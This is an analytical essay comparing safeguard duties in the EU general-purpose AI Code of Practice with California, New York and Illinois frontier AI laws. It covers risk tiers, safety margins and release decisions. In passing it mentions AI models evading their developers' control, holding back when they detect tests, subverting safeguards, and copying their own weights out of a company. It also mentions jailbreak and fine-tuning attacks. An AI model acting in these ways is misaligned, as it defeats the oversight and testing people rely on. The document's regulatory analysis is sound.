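# Proportionate safeguard duties in the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice and US state frontier AI laws

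## The laws, who they cover and the ways a safeguard duty can be written

The European Union and three US states have laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to manage the risk of large-scale harm. The laws cover general-purpose models, which learn from very broad data and can write prose and code or answer questions on almost any subject. Legislators had in mind dangers such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks by itself, or escaping the control of the people running it. The EU's rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation, and in a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply with it. The state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

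These rules all rest on the idea that a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards. A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Examples include a filter that blocks answers about nerve agents, a rule that only vetted customers may use certain features, and tight security around the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy and use to run the model. Safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate use. A filter that stops a poisoner will also block some chemists' legitimate questions. So nobody proposes the strongest safeguards for every model, and the sensible aim is protection in proportion to the risk.

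Legislators writing in 2024 or 2025 had to say how much protection is enough for models that nobody had yet built. A regulator, a court, a standards body or the developer must later decide what counts as enough for a given model. If the developer alone decides, an official may be able to object that it failed to explain or follow its safeguards, but not that the safeguards were too weak.

### Capability thresholds

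Developers usually address the problem with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could do a particular kind of serious damage without safeguards. A developer might set one at the point where a model can guide a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology through growing and spreading a dangerous virus. It then tests each new model against that threshold. It releases a model that falls well short with ordinary safeguards. A model that reaches the threshold, or comes so close that the tests cannot rule it out, needs the stronger safeguards that the developer chose for that level in advance. This approach suits lawmakers because the rule works without anyone knowing which model will reach the threshold or when. The laws leave developers most of the decisions about where to set the threshold, how to test for it and which safeguards it requires. All four laws also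 use computing-power thresholds, which help determine which models and developers the law covers but do not affect how strong the safeguards must be.

### Four ways to write the duty

A legislature can write a safeguard duty in four broad ways, and most real statutes mix them.

The bluntest way to write a safeguard duty is to prescribe the measure. For example, a law could require every developer of a model above a certain size to keep the weights on computers with no internet connection. An inspector can check compliance quickly. But the legislature has to know which measure works, and the rule still binds developers after a better measure appears or attackers learn to get around the old one.

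The law can instead require a result or a degree of care and leave the means open. For example, it can require a developer to take reasonable care that its model does not help anyone make a nerve agent. The legal question is then whether the safeguards are adequate, and a developer with weak ones has broken the law whatever it wrote in its documents. This is hard to prove because a regulator cannot measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass-casualty attack the way it can measure river pollution against a limit, and waiting for the attack would defeat the purpose. A regulator or judge therefore has to reason about whether the precautions were good enough, usually knowing less about the model than the company does.

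Scholars of regulation use the term "management-based regulation" for laws that require a firm to plan and manage its own risk. Under such a law, an AI developer must write down its capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to each, then do what it wrote. Food-safety law has long worked this way, with each factory identifying where contamination could get in and setting controls for those points. The people who know the process best make the decisions, but they also set the standard they must meet. How much that matters depends on whether the regulator can reject a plan as too weak or can only check that a plan exists and that the firm follows it.

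Finally, a law can require only that a developer disclose which dangers it tested for, what it found and which safeguards it applied. The developer then has to do little beyond telling the truth. Any pressure to do better has to come from people who read the disclosures, such as customers, insurers, journalists or legislators drafting new bills.

California's SB 53 is management-based regulation with an added disclosure requirement. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, shows that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it assesses risk and which mitigations it applies. A developer that departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty. Commentators nevertheless tend to classify the American laws as disclosure laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*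 (2026), a law firm's briefing, groups the Californian and New York acts with parts of the EU AI Act as laws that generally make developers assess and disclose how they handle risk, and sets Illinois apart because it adds independent audits. The distinction for Illinois is fair, but the grouping understates California's requirement that developers implement and comply with their frameworks.

California's legislature states in its findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". New York's legislature makes the same point in its own findings. Findings explain why a legislature acted but impose no obligations, and the operative sections of the two acts do not turn this statement into a duty. Illinois's act contains no such statement.

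### Article 55 and systemic risk in the EU

Article 55(1) of the AI Act comes closer to setting a result. It applies to companies that put general-purpose models with systemic risk on the market, which the Act calls providers. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise at EU level from the models' development, sale or use. They must also track and report serious incidents and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

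The article gives no figure for how far a provider must reduce a risk and no test for whether its cybersecurity is adequate. On its face, this leaves a regulator room to find that a provider mitigated too little. It also leaves providers unsure how much they must do, which is much of the reason for having a Code.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines it broadly, to include significant effects on the EU market and on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where the harm can spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that use the model. The European Commission paraphrases this in a Q&A as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact, so the standard changes as models improve.

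A standard that shifts as models improve makes it hard for a company to tell whether the law covers it, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* describes two routes into the category. The first covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning they are at least as capable as the best models of their day. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities once the computation used to train it passes 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the second, the Commission can designate a model using criteria in an annex to the Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

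### The Code's legal status, and who signed

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice in a process open to companies, academics and civil society, and it appeared on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, Safety and Security, is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. It adds detail to Article 55 by having a developer define tiers of risk and justify its safeguards against them.

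Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act. The Commission tells signatories to expect a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance another way. But adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company that follows the Code could still, at least in principle, be found to have breached the Act.

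Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have more legal force. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes of July 2026 marked. Under Article 40, the law presumes that a model conforming to a published harmonised standard meets the obligations the standard covers. If the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. A provider that does not follow those specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If harmonised standards or common specifications are adopted for general-purpose models, developers may therefore have less freedom to decide how to meet Article 55.

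A provider that does not sign the Code has the same statutory duties as one that does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says non-signatories need to demonstrate compliance by other means, so each has to show for itself that its measures are adequate.

The Commission lists 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as many smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, that are unlikely to have a model in the systemic-risk category. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means. Meta refused to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. He also reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had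 accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any of its models that carry systemic risk, and must devise its own evidence to satisfy the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### Who the US state laws cover

The three state laws share definitions, which New York and Illinois took almost word for word from California. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers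 must write and follow a safety framework. Other frontier developers have lighter duties.

The American threshold is ten times the European one. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have high-impact capabilities under the EU's rules but falls outside all three state laws, however capable it turns out to be. The states have no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate such a model. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes to keep them current, but the legislature would have to pass an amendment for any change to take effect.

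The two state laws also differ in territorial reach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 is not explicitly limited to developers based in California, whereas the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. This difference will rarely matter for a model sold across the United States.

The laws aim at catastrophic risk, and the definition has several parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident. And in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

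- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same three branches and the same figures.

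The American definition is much narrower than the EU's concept of systemic risk. A model that manipulated voters on a huge scale could pose a systemic risk in the EU, but no branch of the American definition covers such manipulation. The branch on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful supervision, so it seems to exclude a billion-dollar intrusion in which a criminal directs the model step by step.

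All three laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They exclude risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get substantially the same information "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore use this exclusion by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot.

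### Dates, enforcers and penalties

The EU duties began in August 2025, but Commission enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines are capped at 3% of global annual turnover or 15 million euros, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor's site. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027. Some of the Illinois obligations, including audits, do not apply until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois statute delays the framework duty to the same date.

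For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% comes to $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, whatever the developer's size.

| Law | In force | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of global annual turnover or 15 million euros | Set a result (assess and mitigate); Code signatories also plan and manage their own risk |
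| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | 1 million dollars per violation | Plan and manage own risk, plus disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services for registration filings | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for each later one | Plan and manage own risk, plus disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | State attorney general; the state emergency management agency for registration filings | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for each later one | Plan and manage own risk, plus disclosure and a yearly outside audit |

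## How the EU Code of Practice ties risk levels to mitigations

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code turns Article 55's brief instruction to assess and mitigate systemic risk into a procedure that a developer runs for each model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, each with detailed, numbered measures. The European Commission publishes the official copy. The Code turns the capability thresholds that developers already use into tiers of risk. A developer may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must justify that judgement to the AI Office.

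The procedure is demanding, partly because its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. The chairs and vice-chairs give this estimate in a statement at the start of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the web edition published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

### Writing the framework

Measure 1.1 requires each signatory to write a framework that describes its risk tiers and the reasons for them. For each tier, the framework must also describe, at a high level, the safety and security mitigations the signatory would need once a model reaches that tier.

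METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that tests frontier models, shows what such a tier can look like. Its cyberattack tier begins where a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the template's fictional company must secure the model's weights against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced hacking features, monitor for criminal use and do its best to train the model to refuse harmful requests. METR warns that the Code prescribes none of these tiers or mitigations and that the mitigations may not be sufficient for their tiers, so a signatory that copied the template's structure could still have weak safeguards.

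In the framework, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. The estimate gives the AI Office some notice of when stronger safeguards will be necessary. The developer must also state whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model.

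The company must approve its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The company may well have most of its test results two weeks before release, so the Code does not guarantee that it sets its risk tiers before it knows how the model scored.

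### Finding and measuring the risks

Commitment 2 covers the identification of risks. Every signatory must consider four specified risks, whatever it thinks of their relevance to its model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
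- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks that meet the Act's broad definition of systemic risk. The Code lists examples to consider, including discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The developer determines whether any of these is a systemic risk of its model.

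*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension in the negotiations that preceded this division, over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as harm to fundamental rights. Such harm may be more immediate, but covering it would have left providers less certain of their costs. According to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a briefing by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the third draft moved fundamental rights out of the core list and into a group that developers address only if they find a risk there. The drafters reasoned that a model's developer cannot know all the ways other companies use it, and that those companies should be responsible. A developer can therefore release a model with no risk tier for discrimination, as long as it has a defensible reason for not identifying discrimination as a systemic risk.

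Under Commitment 3, the developer analyses each risk on its list by gathering background information, testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a label, such as "moderate" or "critical", or a range of probabilities set against a range of damage in euros.

Test scores can understate what a model can do. The testers may give it poor instructions or too little computing time, or the model may detect the test and hold back. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The Code requires testers to do this at least as well as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested. If the scenario involves a well-funded group that retrains the model to remove its refusals, the testers should try that too. They must also attack the developer's safeguards, with more thorough attacks when the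 developer's conclusion about the risk depends more on those safeguards.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. If a developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them, but it must count their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also waives outside tests for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning roughly one that scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks and poses no materially greater risk. The reference model must either have completed the full process and been found to have acceptable risks, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. An older model can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

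### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

Under Measure 4.1, each risk tier must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, although the developer may also use other metrics, such as a model's tendencies or a risk estimate. For each risk, there must be at least one tier above any the model has reached, so that the developer always has safeguards planned for a more dangerous model than the one it is releasing.

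These rules have no exceptions for the four specified risks. For any other systemic risk, a developer can use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The four include harmful manipulation, for which tiers are harder to define. Testers can count how many hacking challenges a model solves, but it is much less clear what score would show that a model could mislead an electorate. METR's template has sample tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but for harmful manipulation it has only a note to the developer to define a measurable tier.

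The Code does not specify where any tier should lie, which test should measure it or what score should count. It also sets no level of acceptable risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. The developer has to describe how it will use its tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together, and justify why that method ensures acceptable risk. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, another law firm's briefing, the final Code has less detail than earlier versions on what a framework should contain and relies more on general principles. The firm suspects that the Commission hopes companies will converge on common requirements, and thinks the Code leaves a lack of clarity until they do.

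Other regulatory frameworks share this gap. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper that proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems, reports that no major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specified how to verify compliance technically. The Code partly addresses this by requiring measurable risk tiers, since anyone with access to a model and a test can check whether the model scores above 60%. But someone must still judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and under Measure 4.1 the developer makes that judgement first.

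A regulator could use some of the Code's language to challenge a developer's risk tiers. The tiers must be "appropriate", and the justification must show that the developer's method ensures acceptable risk, not just that a method exists. An official who thought a tier was far too high could argue that it fails both requirements. The developer would reply that the Code gives no figure and leaves the choice to the company that knows the model.

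### The safety margin, with an invented example

Measure 4.1 requires a developer to apply its criteria with a safety margin, in case the real risk is worse than its assessment shows. The model may become more capable after the assessment, and users may get around the mitigations or switch them off. The assessment may also be inaccurate because of under-elicitation, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past. The margin must account for all of this and be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no size or formula for it.

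The following example is invented. A developer sets a tier at 60% on a test of practical biology. Its framework says that a model at that tier needs a filter on answers about dangerous pathogens, identity checks for users who want advanced help with biology, and tighter security for its weights. The new model scores 52%. The developer thinks more skilled testers might get another 10 points out of it, so it adds a 10-point margin for under-elicitation:

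52 + 10 = 62, which is above 60.

The tier counts as reached, so the developer must have the three safeguards in place before release. The developer also needs a higher tier in its framework, because the framework must include a tier that the model has not reached, and the 60% tier no longer qualifies.

Now suppose the developer had chosen a 5-point margin:

52 + 5 = 57, which is below 60.

With the same test result, the model now falls short of the tier, so the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. Setting the tier at 65% would have the same effect, because the model would fall three points short even with the 10-point margin. The outcome therefore depends on the test result and on the tier and margin, both of which the developer chose.

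Evidence can still show that one margin is better than another. Suppose outside evaluators testing a company's previous model got scores 8 points higher than the company's own team did. A 5-point margin would then be hard to defend, because the Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If the gap had been 2 points, a 5-point margin might look generous. An official with the earlier results could make this argument without knowing what level of risk is acceptable in general.

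A real margin would have to cover more than under-elicitation. The developer would also need to allow for improvements after release, perhaps by adding a few more points to the margin on a biology test. Extra points would not account for users learning to get around a filter. For that, the developer might add a second filter or assume in the risk estimate that the first one will sometimes fail.

### Deciding whether to proceed

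Measure 4.2 lets a signatory proceed with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The rule covers development and use as well as release, so it can stop a signatory from continuing to train a model or from running it internally. If the risks are not acceptable, or it is foreseeable that they soon won't be, the signatory must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary and add mitigations. Then it must identify and analyse the risks again and decide again whether they are acceptable.

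A developer can therefore still release a model that reaches a tier. In the example with the 10-point margin, it can do so once the three safeguards are in place and it has assessed the remaining risk as acceptable. If testers get past the pathogen filter in an afternoon, the developer should not be able to conclude that the risk is acceptable, even though it has installed every safeguard its framework lists.

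This rule became firmer late in the drafting process. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released for comment in March 2025, signatories committed to comparing their risk analysis with criteria they had defined beforehand and using the comparison "to inform the decision" whether to proceed. In the final text, they commit to basing that decision on the acceptance determination, and Measure 4.2 adds the word "only". The draft put its detailed rules in separate measures, so the softer commitment does not prove that a developer could have released a model with unacceptable risk, but "inform" would have been weak wording for a regulator to rely on.

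Another change, in the opposite direction, narrowed the commitment on safety mitigations. The draft had developers reduce systemic risks to acceptable levels "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate", but the corresponding commitment in the final Code requires only acceptable levels. Once a model meets the developer's own criteria, that commitment gives the developer less reason to add an inexpensive extra safeguard, so the choice of criteria matters more. The wording may change again, since the chairs have recommended that the Commission review and update the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

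### Justifying the decision to the AI Office

Commitment 7 requires the developer to explain its reasoning in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", with details of the safety margins. It must also state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. Finally, it must explain how the developer made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

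Measure 7.3 requires the developer to provide the evidence behind the justification. The developer must supply all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full, elicited ability, and describe every safety mitigation and its limitations.

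That is much more than a statement that the company followed its own policy. In the invented example, the AI Office would see the 52% score, the margin and the reasons for it, and could read some of the model's answers. If those answers broke off halfway because the testers had set the length limit too low, an official could spot the under-elicitation directly. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, the comments of a company that hosts openly shared models, welcomed the third draft's measure on acceptance criteria for making the process behind release decisions more transparent. That transparency is useful even if no one has the power to overrule the developer.

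A developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report containing the justification. The Code does not require the AI Office's approval before release, so officials may still be reading the justification when the public is already using the model.

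### What reopens the decision

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for finding the risk acceptable. For example, one of the conditions it listed in the report may have come true, or people may have started using the model in a different way. The model may also have gained abilities through further training, new tools or more computing power, or better test methods may have shown that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

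Serious incidents and near misses also count, including those that involve a "similar model". The Code defines this as a model that the developer assumes, based on the information available to it, has materially similar capabilities, tendencies and possible uses. The similar model can be a competitor's, so if criminals used one company's model in a major cyberattack, other companies with comparable models could have to review their own justifications.

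If the developer itself changes the model, it must complete the full assessment and update the report before putting the change on the market. Suppose the developer with the 5-point margin later connects its model to a database of laboratory methods, and the score rises from 52% to 56%. Adding the margin gives 61%, so the developer must now apply the safeguards it avoided at launch.

The developer must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and possible uses have not changed since the last update, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk identified.

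Measure 1.3 applies the same approach to the framework, which the developer must itself assess every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate or no longer being followed. A new technique for bypassing the developer's filters could be such a ground, since the Code mentions mitigations that have become materially less effective. The assessment must cover whether the framework's measures are appropriate for the risks, now and over the next 12 months, and whether the developer has followed them.

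An update can loosen a framework as well as tighten it. If the developer in the example expected its next model to score 63%, it could raise the 60% tier to 75%, provided it could justify the new figure as appropriate. It would have to explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days of approving it.

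## What the Code means by appropriate and proportionate

The Code requires risk tiers, safety margins and mitigations to be "appropriate", so an official who thinks a developer's safeguards are too weak will usually have to argue that they are not appropriate. Samwald and colleagues define the word in the glossary as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A developer may rely on best practice, the state of the art or newer methods that go beyond it.

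### The missing part of the proportionality test

"Suitable" and "necessary" are also terms in the EU's principle of proportionality, which limits what EU authorities can impose. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom are AI Office staff writing in a personal capacity, explain the principle's three tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. A measure is suitable if it is at least minimally effective in serving a legitimate aim. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

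Suppose the AI Office wants a developer to stop its model from helping people make dangerous viruses. A filter that users can bypass by writing in Latin is not suitable. Blocking every question about biology is suitable, but it is not necessary if a narrower filter stops as many dangerous answers. If the total block stopped slightly more, it would be necessary for that extra protection, but it could still be disproportionate because students and doctors would lose a useful tool for a small gain in safety.

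The glossary does not mention weighing a safeguard's benefits against its cost. On a literal reading, a developer can choose the cheapest adequate safeguard but cannot refuse a necessary one because of its cost. This fits Measure 4.2, which allows a developer to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. A developer that cannot afford the safeguards can hold the model back.

General EU law supplies some of the balance that the glossary omits. Proportionality binds the regulator, so any AI Office demand for a particular safeguard would have to be balanced. Mougan and colleagues note that regulators have some discretion when the question needs a complex assessment that a court could not do better in hindsight. A developer could also argue that, because Article 55 is itself an EU measure, courts should not read it as requiring an enormous expense for a trivial gain. That argument is much weaker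 when the safeguard makes the difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable risk of mass casualties.

The balance requirement mostly protects developers from excessive demands. The suitability requirement is more useful to an official trying to show that safeguards are too weak, because a filter that testers can easily defeat does not achieve its purpose, however much it cost.

Leaving cost out of the definition may also encourage developers to hide financial motives. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticised a similar omission in the draft rules for high-risk AI systems (a separate category in the Act), which would have required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". The paper argued that so indeterminate a duty was inconsistent with proportionality and might encourage companies to fudge how much risk reduction was enough. It preferred a standard of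 reasonableness, with open judgements about costs and benefits. Under the Code, a developer that cannot openly cite cost might similarly raise a tier or trim a safety margin by a few points, where the financial motive is harder to see.

Weighing costs openly is difficult too. Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software:

- HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous in this respect, but success is only weak evidence of danger.
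- BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, and takes more effort to set up.
- CyberGym covers the most flaws and is highly realistic, but appears to be the most expensive.

Each test can give a level of assurance that neither of the others can give with less burden, so the regulator cannot choose between them on necessity alone and has to weigh their benefits against their burdens. It might start with the least burdensome test and move to the others if signs of higher risk appear. The authors add that the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, gives considerable weight to testing until the evaluators are confident in their estimate. But they found no clear scientific method for deciding when requiring a test is proportionate. Mitigations are probably harder to balance than tests, because they can also take something useful away from the public.

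### Effort in proportion to the risk

The glossary does not define "proportionate". The word appears in the Code's recitals, the opening paragraphs that guide interpretation, but not in the ten commitments or their measures. The chairs reported in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had been "refining our approach to proportionality", but the final text still does not define the term.

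Under recital (c), the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks should be proportionate to those risks. The recital cites Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act, which concerns the content of codes of practice. Under the recital, the degree of scrutiny, particularly the level of detail in documentation and reporting, should rise and fall with the risk. A developer whose model is close to a dangerous tier should therefore examine it more closely and document it in more detail than one whose model is far below that tier.

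This comparison differs from weighing burden against benefit. If a start-up's model can guide a novice through making a virus, Recital (c) points to heavy safeguards because the danger is great. Weighing burden against benefit would also take account of the start-up's limited means, since Mougan and colleagues would weigh a burden against the provider's size and capacity. They would also consider how far the start-up had caused its own constraints.

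### Best practice, state of the art and adequate

The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available at a given time. If only 5 to 15 companies provide such models, as the drafters assumed, those competitors largely determine what counts as best practice. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A filtering technique that a university has published but no company has adopted could be state of the art without being best practice, so an official could cite it against a developer whose safeguards are normal for the industry.

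Recital (a) strengthens that argument. It recognises that a developer will often need "at least the state of the art" for its measures to be appropriate, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A developer whose model fails every step of a basic biology test may be able to use this exception, but the word "conclusively" makes it very hard to use once the tests leave real doubt. The developer's best reply is that "often" does not mean always, and that a recital is not a commitment.

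The wording of the measures partly supports that reply. The measures expressly require at least the state of the art for the framework, model evaluations, risk estimation and tests of whether safety mitigations work. They require only that the safety and security mitigations themselves be appropriate. A developer must therefore attack its filter with state-of-the-art techniques, but only recital (a) suggests that the filter itself should be state of the art.

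"Adequate" has no definition either. The Code uses it for cybersecurity, as Article 55 does, and for practical matters such as evaluators' staffing and computing budgets. When a developer reviews the adequacy of its framework under Measure 1.3, it has to consider whether the framework's measures are appropriate for the risks, so "adequate" and "appropriate" mean much the same thing there.

Recital (f) partly restores the missing balance. It encourages targeted methods that reduce a danger while keeping useful abilities, such as reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". It also supports recognising developers that demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means. A company with a cheaper filter can rely on this recital, but must show that the filter works at least as well. Under Measure 10.1, it must also keep track of its reasons for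 choosing a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer one, and give them to the AI Office on request.

### What makes a safety mitigation appropriate

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The glossary defines whatever follows "including" as part of the minimum, so robustness is compulsory. The Code mentions jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers something it should refuse, and fine-tuning attacks, which means retraining the model to remove its refusals.

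The developer must also consider how it releases the model. Filtering requests and closing accounts can be appropriate safeguards when customers can reach the model only through the developer's own servers. They may be worthless when anyone can download the weights, because users can then run the model without the filter and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The measure has eight examples of mitigations:

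- filtering and cleaning the training data;
- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out;
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests;
- staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users;
- giving other people tools to reduce the risk;
- techniques that provide quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour, with high assurance;
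- techniques for making groups of AI agents safer, such as identification and incident monitoring;
- other emerging techniques, including defences against a model that can subvert its other safeguards.

A developer doesn't have to use any particular item. Some are everyday engineering, while others, such as the quantitative guarantees, are still largely research aims. The everyday ones had some expert support before the Code appeared. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists about 27 measures. Depending on the risk, 51% to 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would be effective, and 98% considered it technically feasible. But respondents answered on the assumption that companies would carry out the measures well under competent supervision, and only 7.9% of them worked in industry. The survey supports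 filtering as a general approach but is not evidence that a given company's filter works.

The Code relies on testing to show whether mitigations are suitable. Under Appendix 3.3, the developer must consider whether its mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has got around them and how likely their effectiveness is to change. An official could learn a good deal about suitability from those results. Suppose the developer's case for release depends on a pathogen filter, and testers defeat it in nine attempts out of ten. The official can reasonably say the filter is not sufficiently robust without first deciding how much risk society should accept. If testers defeated it once in a thousand attempts, the official would need to know what those successes could lead to, and would again have to judge the acceptance criteria that the developer wrote.

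### Security against a described attacker

Commitment 6 covers security, meaning the protection of model weights from thieves and unauthorised users. Under Measure 6.1, the developer must write a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. Insiders include disgruntled staff, infiltrated spies, and AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company.

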